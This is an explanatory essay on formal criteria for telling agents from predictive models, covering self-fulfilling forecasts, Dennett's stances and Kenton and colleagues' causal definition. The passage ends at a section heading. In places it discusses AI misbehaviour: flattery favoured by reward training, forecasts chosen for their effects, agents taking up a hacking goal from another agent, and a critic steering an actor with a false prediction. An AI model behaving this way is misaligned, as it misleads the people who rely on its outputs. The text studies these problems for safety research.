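# Applying formal agent-detection criteria to predictive models

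## Predictive models, agents and the question put to the criteria

A predictive model is an AI system trained to state what is likely, such as the next word of a text, the answer to a question or the next state of an environment. An agent is, roughly, a system that acts to bring about outcomes. Formal agent-detection criteria are meant to make this rough description precise, using a definition or an equation, so that a researcher can determine whether a given system is an agent. Predictive models are hard to classify with these criteria because a prediction can itself affect the world when people act on it.

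Suppose a newspaper uses a well-regarded model to estimate the chance that a bank will fail within the year, and prints the estimate. If the estimate is 5%, depositors stay calm and the bank very likely survives. If it is 90%, depositors rush to withdraw their money and the bank very likely fails. Either estimate can look accurate afterwards, so a bank failure that follows a 90% estimate reveals very little about why the model produced that estimate.

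Perhaps the bank's balance sheet was in bad shape, the model had good information about how depositors behave, and 90% was a fair estimate. The model would then be an *epistemic system*, meaning that only what is true or likely shapes its outputs. Alternatively, the model may have answered 90% because of the effect that forecast would have. A bank in a run is easier to forecast than one that is just getting by, so training that rewards accuracy however it is achieved could end up favouring the answer that starts the run. That would make the model an *instrumental system*, one whose outputs depend on their expected effects.

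An epistemic system can model its own influence. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes honest prediction from prediction that aims to influence outcomes, and its honest predictor may well forecast the effects of its own published answers. The predictor is honest because its prior assumptions, model class and data determine the answer, and no preference about the answer's effects plays any part. The bank example is difficult even under this definition. If forecasts of 5% and 90% would each come true once published, the facts about the bank don't determine which one the predictor gives, so something else has to determine it.

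### Three kinds of predictive model

A *world model* takes the current state of an environment and an action, and outputs probabilities for the next state. *Math for AI safety* (2026) writes this as $T(z_{t+1} \mid z_t, a_t)$, where $z_t$ is the state at time $t$ and $a_t$ is the action. The training data are usually recordings of states, actions and what came next. For the bank, the state might be today's deposits, the action might be printing a forecast, and the next state would be tomorrow's deposits. Because the action is an input, the rule for choosing actions, known as a policy, has to come from somewhere else. The world model assigns a probability to every possible course of events only once somebody fixes the policy.

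An *oracle* takes a question and returns an answer, often a probability. Its developers may train it on past questions with known outcomes, but the word describes a use more than a design, so a language model is also an oracle if people only ask it questions. Older writing on AI risk often used the word differently. Bengio and colleagues note that earlier oracle research mostly tried to contain a fully formed superintelligence, which is an agent rather than a predictive model in the sense used here.

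*Language models* need more care because one product name can cover several different objects. The base model takes in text and outputs a probability for each word, or piece of a word, that could come next. Training adjusts the network's weights to give more probability to the word that actually came next in a human text. The training loss depends only on this probability. During this stage the network never receives its own output as input, so, as Conjecture's *Simulators* (2022) points out, it has no direct incentive to steer its own prompts.

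For most chat products, developers then train the network further on instructions paired with good answers. They commonly follow this with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people judge whole answers and training makes the kind they prefer more probable. This feedback makes training select for an effect of the answer, the rater's approval, and a flattering answer can win more approval than an accurate one. Bengio and colleagues see this as a selection pressure toward outputs that steer the world, but the pressure alone doesn't establish what the finished network is like.

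One experiment shows how hard it is to tell from a trained network's behaviour whether it is pursuing a goal. In *Seeing the Goal, Missing the Truth*, Cao, Jiang and Xu (2026) had language models rate companies on measures such as sentiment and competition, which should not depend on who will use the ratings. When the researchers disclosed the intended use, such as predicting stock returns, the ratings moved toward that use. A model that only predicts text would also change its ratings, because the stated purpose is part of the text it continues, so the shift looks instrumental but does not show that the model chose its ratings to serve that purpose. The shift also improved results for the period before the model's knowledge cutoff, which suggests that the disclosure helped the model draw on outcomes in its training data.

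In the last form, the model runs in a loop with tools. A surrounding program passes the model's text to a search engine, a code interpreter or a trading account, and feeds the result back as new input. *Computing with Agentic Oracles* (2026) calls an oracle "agentic" if it has either of two capabilities. The first is controlling its own work toward a goal by splitting a task into parts, judging partial results, revising the plan and deciding when to stop. The second is access to an environment that it can inspect or change. A chatbot with no tools might therefore qualify if it plans its own line of inquiry.

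### What counts as the system

Whoever asks whether "the model" is an agent could be asking about at least four different things.

The narrowest is the *frozen model*, the trained network whose weights no longer change. The same text always produces the same probabilities, and nothing that happens to the bank changes the network.

A wider unit also includes the *creation process*, the training or design that produced the network. Suppose the developer waits a year, compares several versions of the model by how their printed forecasts turned out, and keeps the best one. A version that starts bank runs might win because its forecasts helped make themselves come true. The selection responds to those effects even though no frozen version does, so the network and the developer together now favour forecasts for what they brought about. Bengio and colleagues forbid choosing among saved versions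 by errors measured after release in their design.

The *character* in the text is another candidate for the agent. In 2022 Conjecture, an AI safety company, proposed that a language model is best thought of as a simulator, something like a law of physics for text, and the people in the text as simulacra, which unfold under that law. For example, a base model asked to continue a memo by a speculator who has bet against a bank may write a competent plan for starting a run. The speculator wants the bank to fail, but the network would just as readily continue a memo by the bank's chief executive, and it would stop simulating either of them if the next line moved to another scene. Conjecture calls the general claim the "prediction orthogonality thesis": a model whose objective is prediction can simulate agents with any goal, at any level of skill up to the limit of the model's own power. Conjecture's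 essay quotes the philosopher David Chalmers, who had made a similar observation about GPT-3, comparing it to "a chameleon that can take the shape of many different agents".

The simulator view is attractive for base models because it explains how a network with no goal of its own can produce goal-directed text. But Conjecture says that GPT is a simulator insofar as training has actually given it the prediction objective and nothing further, and whether a particular network meets that condition is close to what an agent-detection criterion would be used to determine. The view also fits less well after reward training, which favours one character, the helpful assistant, over thousands of others. The network and the character may then be harder to distinguish.

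The widest unit is the *deployed loop*, which consists of the network, prompt, memory, tools and the program that connects them. The loop can have a goal that is not in the network's weights. *Math for AI safety* describes the Hugging Face incident of July 2026, in which hundreds of AI agents took up the goal of hacking the site after another AI agent, rather than a human, supplied it. Someone who had examined only the frozen network beforehand might have correctly concluded that it had no such goal.

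### Dennett's three stances

Most of the criteria draw on an idea of the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who distinguished three strategies for predicting what a thing will do. The physical stance uses the laws of physics and the thing's physical make-up. The design stance uses what the thing is for, as when a person who sets an alarm clock for seven expects it to ring at seven without considering the gears. The intentional stance treats the thing as a rational agent with beliefs and desires, and predicts whatever such an agent would do. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) gives some examples. Saying that a falling stone "wants" the ground gains nothing, because one must still explain why it falls in a parabola, and Newton's laws do that directly. A thermostat is a borderline case, since "if it is too cold, start heating" and "keep the temperature near the setting" are about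 equally simple. The policy network of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, is entirely reactive when it runs without search, but a mechanical description of it would be a huge list of seemingly arbitrary weights, while "it wants to win at Go" is far shorter. For the model in the bank case, the design stance gives "it states the most likely answer" and the intentional stance might give "it wants the bank to fail". Dennett's test is which description predicts better for the effort, so on this approach whether something is an agent depends partly on who is predicting its behaviour and with what resources.

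### Who accepts the distinction

The classic statement in favour is Holden Karnofsky's *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012). Karnofsky, then co-director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, was reviewing a small institute that worked on the dangers of advanced AI. His example was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one, and has no goal that would be served by tricking anybody into taking it. He illustrated the difference between a "tool" and an "agent" with two short programs. Both first calculate which action would maximise some parameter, given a fixed set of data. The tool then summarises the calculation for a user, while the agent executes the action. He argued that programmers who can separate the two steps can always choose to have the program summarise the calculation instead of acting on it.

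The argument depends heavily on that condition. A programmer who writes a route planner can see the two steps in the code, but nobody writes the steps inside a trained network. Karnofsky also conceded in passing that one could fit a utility function to Google Maps' behaviour, "as to any set of actions". He thought this harmless, but it is a problem for anyone who hopes to detect goals from behaviour alone.

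Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Singularity Institute replied the same year. *Can we evaluate the "tool versus agent" AGI prediction?*, a later look back at the exchange, sums up two of his points, that tool AI is not trivial to build and that it is not obviously how people should or will build general AI. Even a program that "just summarises" needs someone to specify what a good summary is. If the measure is what the user believes after reading it, the program is choosing among explanations by their effect on a person, which is a milder form of the instrumental pattern. One commenter under *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* argued that an oracle built to be correct, and able to model the effect of its own answers, would issue self-fulfilling prophecies. Another objected that each question might use up the oracle's whole utility function, leaving it no motive to influence later questions.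 Even so, the oracle could still give a self-fulfilling answer to the present question.

*Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, by the independent writer Gwern, makes a different argument, that agents have practical advantages over tools. Drivers want to reach their destination, not just get directions, so the market will favour systems that act. Acting also helps a system learn, since it can choose which data to look at and how long to compute. And an agent can always do what a tool does by declining to act, so with enough data to learn when to hold back, it should never do worse. These arguments are about which systems people will build, and they rely on the distinction between tools and agents rather than undermine it. Gwern's remark on traffic challenges the distinction more directly. Countless drivers follow Google Maps, so its predictions change the traffic they describe, sometimes for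 the worse, and no hard boundary separates the algorithm from its environment. But a system's outputs can have effects without being chosen for them, as when a route planner jams a side street every evening though the jam played no part in how it picks routes.

Bengio and colleagues are the clearest recent defenders of the distinction between predictive models and agents. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), which proposed the question-answering design called Scientist AI, states flatly that a pre-trained language model is not goal-directed, because it does not act to push its environment toward a preferred state. The 2026 paper is warier, holding that training on human writing plausibly leads such models to imitate human drives. The distinction still stands, but pre-trained language models have become a less secure example of it. Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in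 Humans and AI*, report the common usage, on which image classifiers and the protein-structure program AlphaFold are not agents because they only predict and categorise. Instead of a single yes or no, they prefer a profile of seven capacities, including goal-directedness, planning and autonomy. *Instrumentality makes agents agenty*, a post on the Alignment Forum, likewise proposes a scale, which runs from a predictor that training grades immediately on each output to a game player that needs thousands of intermediate steps before any reward arrives.

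*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) concludes that goal-directedness "cannot claim to be an objective measure" and indicates only how well a formal model fits the system. If so, two competent observers could disagree about whether the bank forecaster is goal-directed without either being wrong. Some formalisms also make the distinction between agents and predictors less clear. *Math for AI safety* presents the familiar view of an agent as a utility maximiser alongside a view of it as an active predictor, and both include a world model. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, discuss a framing in which prediction is search through hypotheses and planning is search through policies. Given this overlap, the type of computation alone is unlikely to distinguish an agent from a predictor, but it may be possible to tell them apart by what the search is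 for.

### The evidence available

Agent-detection criteria can use four main kinds of evidence about a predictive model. The first is intervention. A researcher changes what the forecasts lead to, for example by sealing them for a year instead of publishing them, and checks whether the forecasts adapt, or whether a network trained under the new arrangement makes different ones. The second is recorded behaviour. The researcher compares how well a goal and a plain input-output rule explain an existing log of questions and answers. The third is predictive fit, which measures how much better than chance a supposed goal, such as a bank's failure, predicts the model's choices. The fourth is the network's internal activity, which a researcher can search for traces of a goal or a plan. A bank regulator who holds only last year's forecasts can use the log and test a supposed goal against it, but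 would need the developer's help to retrain the network or examine its internal activity.

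## The causal definition: changing what actions do and watching for adaptation

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022; journal version 2023) gives the most fully worked-out criterion based on intervention. It starts from Dennett's idea that reasons move an agent. An agent picks an action because it expects a certain result and wants that result, so it should pick differently if the action led to a different result. The paper therefore defines an agent, roughly, as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects on the world.

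Their example of an agent is a firm that sets its price to maximise profit. If the firm learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price, it would probably charge a different amount. Their contrasting example is a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe. The rock would stay the same size if the pipe were wider.

This definition concerns what a system would do in circumstances that may never occur, so a log of past behaviour can't show whether the system meets it. A researcher has to change something, and can use a causal model to state exactly what.

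### Causal graphs and interventions

A causal graph has a node for each variable and an arrow, or edge, wherever one variable directly affects another. A variable's direct causes are called its parents, and the variables it directly affects are called its children. Each variable has an equation that determines its value from the values of its parents and random noise.

Kenton and colleagues illustrate this with a mouse in the middle of three squares in a row. The mouse's choice to go left or right is the variable $D$. The floor is icy and the mouse may slip, so its choice influences its new position $X$ without fully determining it. The position affects $U$, which is 1 if the mouse gets some cheese and 0 otherwise. The graph is $D \to X \to U$.

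An *intervention* replaces one equation and leaves the others unchanged. If an experimenter lifts the mouse into the right-hand square regardless of what it chose, the experimenter has performed the intervention $\mathrm{do}(X = \text{right})$. This may change the chance of cheese, but it doesn't change the choice the mouse has already made.

Interventions are also a general way to find edges. To check for an edge from $W$ to $V$, the experimenter holds every other variable fixed, sets $W$ to one value and then another, and checks whether $V$ behaves differently. If it does for at least one setting of the other variables, there is an edge. Kenton and colleagues call this leave-one-out causal discovery, and it recovers the correct graph even when the graph contains loops.

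The graph $D \to X \to U$ is not enough to distinguish a mouse from a marble. A marble that rolls right because the floor tilts that way also has a direction, ends up in a square and may reach some cheese.

### Mechanism variables

To tell the two apart, Kenton and colleagues add a second variable for each original one. The *mechanism variable* $\tilde{V}$ determines how $V$ depends on its parents. In the mouse example, $\tilde{D}$ is the mouse's decision rule. $\tilde{X}$ describes the ice by the probability $p$ that the mouse ends up where it chose to go. $\tilde{U}$ describes where the cheese tends to be by the probability $q$ that it is on the right. They call the resulting model a mechanised causal model and the original variables object-level variables.

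Causal modellers usually assume that mechanisms do not influence one another. For instance, some countries are more mountainous than others, but temperature depends on altitude in the same way in all of them. A decision rule breaks this assumption, because a mouse that knows the cheese has moved will follow a different rule. The causal definition identifies agents by these dependencies, which are represented as edges between mechanisms.

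Mechanism variables also let researchers distinguish interventions that the system can adapt to from those it can't. Suppose the mouse faces the same situation many times and learns only from earlier trials. If the experimenter moves the mouse by hand in a single trial, after its learning has settled, the mouse can't change its rule in response. This is an object-level intervention. If the experimenter makes the ice more slippery in every trial, the mouse can learn this and adjust. This is a mechanism intervention. Researchers also call the two types post-policy and pre-policy interventions, according to whether they come after or before the system settles on its policy.

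*Agency from a causal perspective*, by MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, gives the example of Mr Jones, a gardener who runs a sprinkler to keep his grass green. If somebody replaces the lawn with a type of grass that needs less water, he can change his watering habits, but only if somebody tells him or he has some way to notice. Likewise, a capable agent under test that never learns of a change will look just like the rock, so a researcher who sees no adaptation must first check that the system learned of the change.

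### The mouse's choice in numbers

In the original example the mouse slips with probability 0.25, so $p = 0.75$, and the cheese is on the right with probability $q = 0.9$. A mouse that chooses right gets the cheese if it stays on course and the cheese is on the right, or if it slips and the cheese is on the left:

$$P(\text{cheese} \mid \text{right}) = pq + (1-p)(1-q) = 0.675 + 0.025 = 0.70.$$

Choosing left gives the remaining 0.30, so the mouse should go right. The same formula shows what happens when the experimenter changes the ice or the cheese.

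| Chance of slipping | Chance cheese is on the right | Cheese if it chooses right | Cheese if it chooses left | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.30 | right |
| 0.25 | 0.6 | 0.55 | 0.45 | right |
| 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.70 | left |
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.70 | left |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.30 | right |

Moving most of the cheese to the left flips the best choice. Making the ice so slippery that the mouse usually ends up on the wrong side also flips it, because the mouse then does better by aiming away from the cheese. If both changes happen together, they cancel out. In general, right is best when $p$ and $q$ are both above one half or both below it.

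Lowering $q$ from 0.9 to 0.6 doesn't change the best choice. An experimenter who tried only that change would see no adaptation and might conclude that the mouse doesn't respond to the cheese. The experimenter can establish an edge by observing one flip, but has to try every setting to rule one out.

With the ice held at $p = 0.75$, changing $q$ from 0.9 to 0.1 changes the mouse's rule, so there is an edge $\tilde{U} \to \tilde{D}$. With the cheese held at $q = 0.9$, changing $p$ from 0.75 to 0.25 also changes the rule, so there is an edge $\tilde{X} \to \tilde{D}$. The ice and the cheese do not respond to the mouse's rule, so no edges run the other way.

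### Terminal edges and the two algorithms

The mouse responds to both the ice and the cheese, but the ice matters to it only because of the cheese. Kenton and colleagues capture this difference with the *terminal edge*, which marks a variable that the system values for its own sake. An edge $\tilde{W} \to \tilde{V}$ is terminal if it meets two conditions:

1. $\tilde{V}$ still responds to $\tilde{W}$ after the researcher has made the children of $W$ ignore $W$.
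2. $\tilde{V}$ no longer responds to $\tilde{W}$ after the researcher has made the children of $V$ ignore $V$.

The researcher cuts these links by intervening on mechanisms, so that the system under test can know about the cut.

The edge from the cheese meets both conditions. $U$ has no children, so there is nothing to cut for the first condition and the response remains. For the second, suppose the floor moves the mouse left or right at random, whatever the mouse chooses. The mouse then has no reason to change its rule when the cheese moves, so the response disappears. The edge from the ice fails the first condition. If a lottery hands out the cheese regardless of where the mouse stands, the mouse's position no longer matters, and the mouse stops adjusting to the ice.

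The second condition excludes responses that have no purpose. For example, a mouse's legs might turn toward the smell of cheese by reflex, even on a floor where turning brings it no closer. Its movements depend on where the cheese is, but they would do so even if they had no effect, so the edge is not terminal and the turning does not count as a decision.

Kenton and colleagues turn these tests into two algorithms. The first uses the intervention results to find every edge by the leave-one-out method, then checks which edges between mechanisms are terminal. For each terminal edge $\tilde{W} \to \tilde{V}$, the second algorithm labels $V$ a decision and $W$ a utility, meaning something the decision serves. It assigns decisions and utilities to the same agent if a chain of terminal edges connects them. The mouse example has one terminal edge, so $D$ is a decision, $U$ is its utility and $X$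 is an ordinary chance variable. If there are no terminal edges, the algorithm identifies no agents.

The procedure requires a lot of computation. In the comments on *Discovering Agents* (2022), zac_kenton's Alignment Forum summary of the paper, Kenton guessed that the computation grows with the square of the number of variables. That estimate fits the number of pairs to compare, but the leave-one-out method printed in the paper also loops over every combination of values of the remaining variables, and the number of combinations grows exponentially. A large model would need fewer variables or a more efficient search, which the paper allows for.

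### What the correctness theorem proves

Kenton and colleagues prove that the two algorithms give the right answer under five assumptions. In plain words, these are:

1. Each agent's decisions and utilities form one connected cluster, with at least one of each, and different agents have separate clusters. A decision and a utility are connected if the decision affects the utility.
2. Agents always choose the best available rule given what the others do, whatever mechanism interventions the researcher makes. This implies that they know about the interventions.
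3. When two rules are equally good, an agent breaks the tie the same way every time, so it never switches without a reason.
4. Only decisions have mechanisms with incoming terminal edges.
5. The researcher can make any variable depend on its parents in any deterministic way.

According to the theorem, if a real system is a game of this kind, the algorithms recover its true graph, including which variables are decisions, which are utilities and which belong to the same agent.

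The proof for decisions starts with a decision $D$ that affects a utility $U$ along some path. The fifth assumption lets the researcher make each variable on the path copy the one before it, so that $U$ is 1 exactly when $D$ is 1. The agent then sets $D$ to 1, by the second assumption. When the researcher reverses the last step, so that $U$ is 1 exactly when $D$ is 0, the agent switches $D$ to 0, which reveals the edge. The researcher then cuts off all the effects of $D$. Every rule is now equally good, so the third assumption rules out a switch, and the edge counts as terminal.

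The other half of the proof, that the algorithms never label a non-decision as a decision, follows almost directly from the fourth assumption, which states that non-decisions have no incoming terminal edges. The theorem therefore shows that the procedure finds ideal agents in a system already assumed to contain them, but not that whatever it finds in an unknown system should be called an agent.

Several of the assumptions would be hard to meet in practice. For the bank forecaster, the fifth would require researchers to be able to make the bank's survival depend on the printed forecast in any way they chose, and the second would require the system to respond perfectly to each arrangement. The third is also hard to meet for a system that learns, because its behavior may drift at random once its choices stop mattering, and a researcher could mistake the drift for a response.

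Kenton and colleagues also give a weaker guarantee. The second algorithm will find any decision if two conditions hold. The model must include a utility, or a step on the way to one, that matters enough to shape the agent's behaviour, and the researcher must have interventions that change the agent's best policy and to which the agent can respond. If only these conditions hold, the algorithm may also report decisions that do not exist.

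The paper describes two cases that break the first assumption. One is a game in which a robot helps a human whose preferences it can't observe directly. Both have the same utility, so the algorithm merges them into a single agent. In the other, agent A's action affects only agent B's utility, while B's action affects the utilities of both. A can still influence its own utility, because B responds to the rule A follows. But no path leads from A's action to A's utility, so the algorithm labels both as chance variables.

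### The rock, the thermostat and the frozen policy

The rock in the pipe is the easiest case, since its size does not respond to any change in the pipe. The thermostat is harder. Suppose somebody alters a heater so that it cools the room. An existing thermostat will still switch it on when the room is cold, making the room colder. The thermostat does not adapt, so on its own it is not an agent. But if the designers had known about the heater, they would probably have built a different thermostat. Kenton and colleagues conclude that the thermostat together with its creation process is an agent.

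They reach the same two conclusions about reinforcement learning, in which a program improves its policy by trial and error to earn more reward. If the environment changes during training, training produces a different policy, so the training process counts as an agent. Once training ends, the policy is frozen and will generally go on as before even when its actions begin to have different effects, so it is generally not an agent. This applies even to a program that plays a game brilliantly. On this definition, its skill is like the rock's good fit, except that the skill was produced by a process that did respond to consequences.

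Kenton and colleagues recommend including the creation process when the aim is to detect goal-directed behaviour, because simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from whatever made them. But designers adapt almost everything they make to its purpose, so nearly any tool would count as part of an agent along with its maker. A positive result for a system and its creation process together therefore shows that something selected the system for its effects, but not that the system would pursue those effects by itself.

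Tom Everitt, one of the paper's authors, addressed this problem in the comments on the Alignment Forum summary. He said that evolution in another world would have given humans different spinal reflexes, so a reflex expresses a "decision" by evolution, much as the thermostat inherits its agency from its designers. He hoped to develop a notion of "proper agents", which are agentic in themselves. Humans would qualify because they can adapt to a new environment without evolving again. The later post on Mr Jones and his sprinkler suggests grading such cases by how quickly they adapt. A person who feels cold puts on a coat, while a species may grow warmer fur over many generations. Researchers could detect the difference by making an intervention last minutes in one experiment and generations in another.

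### Who decides what counts as a mechanism?

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) proposes a different measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), and criticizes the causal definition in an appendix. Matt MacDermott and Everitt worked on both the causal definition and this paper. The main objection is that *Discovering Agents* never defines what makes a variable a mechanism.

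Their example is another mouse, which sees whether the cheese is on the left or the right and moves toward it. One can draw this with ordinary variables for the position of the cheese, the mouse's movement and whether the mouse gets the cheese. The position affects the movement, and both affect the result. This drawing has no mechanism variables, so it can't have terminal edges, and the algorithm finds no agent. But one can also treat the position of the cheese as a mechanism, since it determines which movement leads to the cheese. The mouse's response to it then becomes an edge between mechanisms, and the algorithm finds an agent. MacDermott and colleagues regard the two drawings as essentially the same causal model, yet the algorithm gives opposite results for them.

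Ryan Carey, another researcher who works on causal models of agents, raised a related worry in a 2022 comment on the Alignment Forum summary. He wrote that before applying the definition to a physical system, one must know what counts as a policy and which of its causes count as representations of the system's influence on the world. He asked whether a spinal reflex is a policy, and whether an ant's decision to fight comes from a desire to save its queen. He doubted that these questions have objectively right answers, and thought the definition was more useful for showing how hard it is to identify agents than for identifying them.

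Everitt replied that repeated situations provide a natural division. An appendix to *Discovering Agents* shows this for a program that repeatedly chooses among several options and receives a reward each time. The graph starts with two rounds, and the policy in round two depends on the choice and reward in round one. Removing that choice and reward from the graph leaves a direct edge from the reward mechanism to the later policy, because they had carried the influence between the two. Merging each mechanism with its counterpart in the other round then leaves a single terminal edge from the reward mechanism to the policy.

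This reply works well for systems that face the same situation repeatedly and learn between rounds, but the modeller still has to choose how long a round lasts. In MacDermott's mouse example, if each sighting of cheese is a new round, the mouse has one fixed rule, "go toward the cheese", and the test is whether that rule would change if approaching cheese stopped benefiting the mouse. If the cheese stays put for a hundred steps and the modeller counts all of them as one round, the mouse's change of direction when the cheese moves can look like a change of rule. There is no obvious length to choose for a model that answers millions of unrelated questions.

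Kenton and colleagues had themselves conceded that the results depend on the modeller in another way, because whether a variable is a decision, a utility or a matter of chance depends on which other variables are in the graph. Their example has three variables: a blueprint for a thermometer, the thermometer built from it, and whether its reading is correct. With all three in the model, the blueprint is a decision and correctness is its utility. If the modeller leaves out the blueprint, the thermometer becomes a decision and correctness is its utility. If the modeller leaves out correctness, the blueprint is a decision and the thermometer is its utility. They consider all three descriptions reasonable, since somebody did decide to make that thermometer to get correct readings. In the abstract of the journal version, reprinted as Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2024), *Discovering Agents (Abstract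 Reprint)*, they added that the procedure works "given a set of variables and under certain assumptions".

The thermometer example is a milder problem than MacDermott's mouse example. The algorithm finds an agent in all three versions of the thermometer example, and only the labels change, whereas in the mouse example the agent disappears. Kenton wrote in a comment on the forum summary that he expected that a coarser choice of variables would not change whether an agent is present, though he had no results to show this. The paper says, more cautiously, that the choice may affect "whether agents are discovered".

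*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) generalises this dependence, arguing that anyone who calls a system an agent has already made four choices: where the system's boundary lies, which causal variables to use, what counts as pursuing a goal and which changes in behaviour count as adaptation. It adds that, in some cases, a system qualifies as an agent under one plausible set of causal variables but not under another. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) objects that this makes agency a property of the observer's perspective rather than an objective feature of the system. The problem is real, but the objection doesn't supply the missing rule for choosing variables. The causal definition can still give objective answers once the variables are fixed, just as speed is objective once a reference frame is chosen.

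### Later revisions

*Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (Miehling, Natesan Ramamurthy et al., 2025) adopts the causal definition but replaces its yes-or-no verdict with degrees. Its "functional agency" requires a system to generate actions toward an objective, represent how actions relate to outcomes, and adapt when that relation changes. A thermostat reacts to the temperature but does not model outcomes or adapt, which fits the causal definition's verdict that a thermostat by itself is not an agent. A human reaches the top level on all three requirements. A language model falls between the two, since its model of outcomes consists of correlations and it adapts through the context it is given.

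Miehling and colleagues based these ratings on their own judgement, without running the discovery algorithms. For language models, they count a change of behaviour within a conversation as adaptation even though the model's parameters stay the same, which differs from the treatment of frozen policies in *Discovering Agents*. They also require a model of outcomes, which adds a condition about the inside of the system to a definition that had been based only on behaviour.

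*Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) revises the mathematics more thoroughly. It no longer gives utilities their own nodes in the graph, and instead treats a utility as a function of other variables. This is because one agent might want as many bicycles in the world as possible and another as few as possible. Separate nodes for their utilities would be linked by logic rather than cause, which a causal graph can't represent properly. The paper defines a mechanism variable as an agent, relative to a utility function and a standard of rationality, if it responds rationally to that utility in every circumstance. The usual standard is that the agent picks a best response, but the definition allows others.

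By itself, this would make everything an agent. A rock responds perfectly to a utility function that gives every outcome the same value, since any behaviour would score equally well. Jørgensen and colleagues therefore define a *non-trivial* agent as one whose behaviour, given the same inputs, differs between at least two settings of the other mechanisms. This restores the requirement of adaptation and excludes the rock.

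They also prove a first result on whether a change of description can create an agent. Suppose a simpler model faithfully summarises a detailed one, so that interventions in one have matching effects in the other. If the detailed mechanisms behind a variable never respond to anything, and the summary does not merge different values of that variable's parents, then the variable is not a non-trivial agent in the summary either. The second condition is needed because merging values can make a fixed rule look like adaptation. If a summary records both −1 and −20 degrees as "cold", a fixed device that treats the two differently will seem to change its rule for "cold" days when the winter gets harsher. The theorem partly supports Kenton's expectation about coarser variables.

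Jørgensen and colleagues then used their framework in a simulation of five countries with 1,000 citizens in total. Each country votes on how much to pollute, and each citizen weighs the benefits of the country's own pollution against its costs and those of the world total. The researchers changed citizens' preferences, as a tax or a campaign might, and computed the level at which no citizen would gain by acting differently. They then tried to predict the same results from a simpler model in which each country $c$ is a single agent with the utility

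$$U_c = A_c q_c - B_c q_c^2 - D_c Q_W^2,$$

where $q_c$ is the country's pollution, $Q_W$ is the world total, and the other letters are the country's preference parameters. A neural network learned how changes in the citizens' preferences translate into changes in those of the country. As a baseline, the researchers predicted that pollution would stay at its original level.

| Voting method | Error when countries are agents | Baseline error | Improvement |
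|---|---|---|---|
| Vickrey-Clarke-Groves | 0.062 | 1.254 | 95.0% |
| Median vote | 0.142 | 1.248 | 88.6% |
| Random dictator | 5.077 | 4.645 | −9.3% |

Under the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves method, in which payments give voters a reason to report their preferences honestly, a country responds to changes almost exactly as a single agent would, and median voting comes close to this. When one randomly chosen citizen decides, treating the country as an agent predicts its responses less accurately than assuming that nothing changes. This failure is weaker evidence than the two successes because it may only mean that the network couldn't learn the translation for such a noisy method.

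The simulation shows that researchers can measure how well an agent model predicts a system's responses to intervention, without requiring the perfect rationality assumed by the original theorem. It doesn't test whether agents can be discovered from scratch, because the researchers built the citizens as agents and chose the form of the countries' utility in advance. MacDermott and colleagues had described the 2022 procedure as theoretical, not practical, and neither of these later papers runs it on a trained network. Everitt wrote in 2022 that the procedure's main value was to clarify concepts, and that it was "almost irrelevant" whether practical algorithms exist.

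## Applying the causal definition to predictors

Under the causal definition, a system is an agent if it responds to the effects of its outputs. If nobody acts on a predictor's outputs, their only effect may be the score the predictor receives in training. Whether it counts as an agent then depends on whether the modeller includes that score in the causal graph. Kenton and colleagues analyse two systems that contain predictors, and because of this modelling choice, their definition classifies one predictor as an agent but not the other.

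### The critic

Many reinforcement learning programs have two parts: an actor that chooses actions and a critic that predicts how much reward each action will bring. In the simplest version, the actor makes a single choice $A$. The choice leads to a state $S$, and the state determines the reward $R$. The critic's output $Q$ is a list with one predicted reward for each possible action. The actor just follows the critic's advice, so its utility is the critic's prediction for the action it chose, $Y = Q(A)$. The critic's utility depends on how close that prediction came to the actual reward:

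$$W = -(R - Y)^2.$$

This is an ordinary squared-error score, and it reaches its maximum of 0 when the prediction is exactly right.

Suppose the chosen action earns a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and nothing otherwise. The critic's expected score is highest when it predicts 0.7. If a researcher changes the environment so that the reward arrives only 20% of the time, a critic that is still learning will come to predict 0.2, so an edge runs from the mechanism of $S$ to the critic's rule. This edge is not terminal, because the critic would not respond to changes in the state if the reward no longer depended on the state. The edge from the mechanism of $W$ is terminal, so $Q$ is a decision and $W$ is its utility. The actor's choice is also a decision, with $Y$ as its utility. No terminal edge connects the two pairs, so the algorithm identifies the actor and the critic as separate agents,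 even though the critic only predicts.

Kenton and colleagues use this example to correct a modelling mistake. In 2019 the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano questioned whether causal graphs are a reliable guide to a system's incentives, because one could reasonably draw this program with the critic as its only agent. In that graph, the path from the critic's output to its utility does not pass through $S$ or $R$, so a researcher would wrongly conclude that the program is not trying to influence the state or the reward. The two-agent graph avoids this mistake, as does a coarser graph that treats the whole program as one agent.

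Even the correct graph can fail to show a way for the critic to raise its score. Suppose one action always gives a reward of 1 and a second gives 0 or 3 with equal probability. An accurate critic predicts 1 and 1.5, the actor chooses the second action, and the critic's expected score is −2.25. If the critic instead predicted 0 for the second action, the actor would choose the first, the prediction of 1 would be exactly right, and the critic would score 0. The false prediction doesn't lower the critic's score because $W$ counts only the action the actor takes.

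The graph doesn't show this strategy because no arrow runs from $Q$ to $A$; the critic affects the actor only because the actor's rule responds to the critic's rule. The assumptions behind the correctness theorem exclude such strategies, and Kenton and colleagues leave open which real agents would learn to influence their utility this way.

### The click predictor and instrumental control incentives

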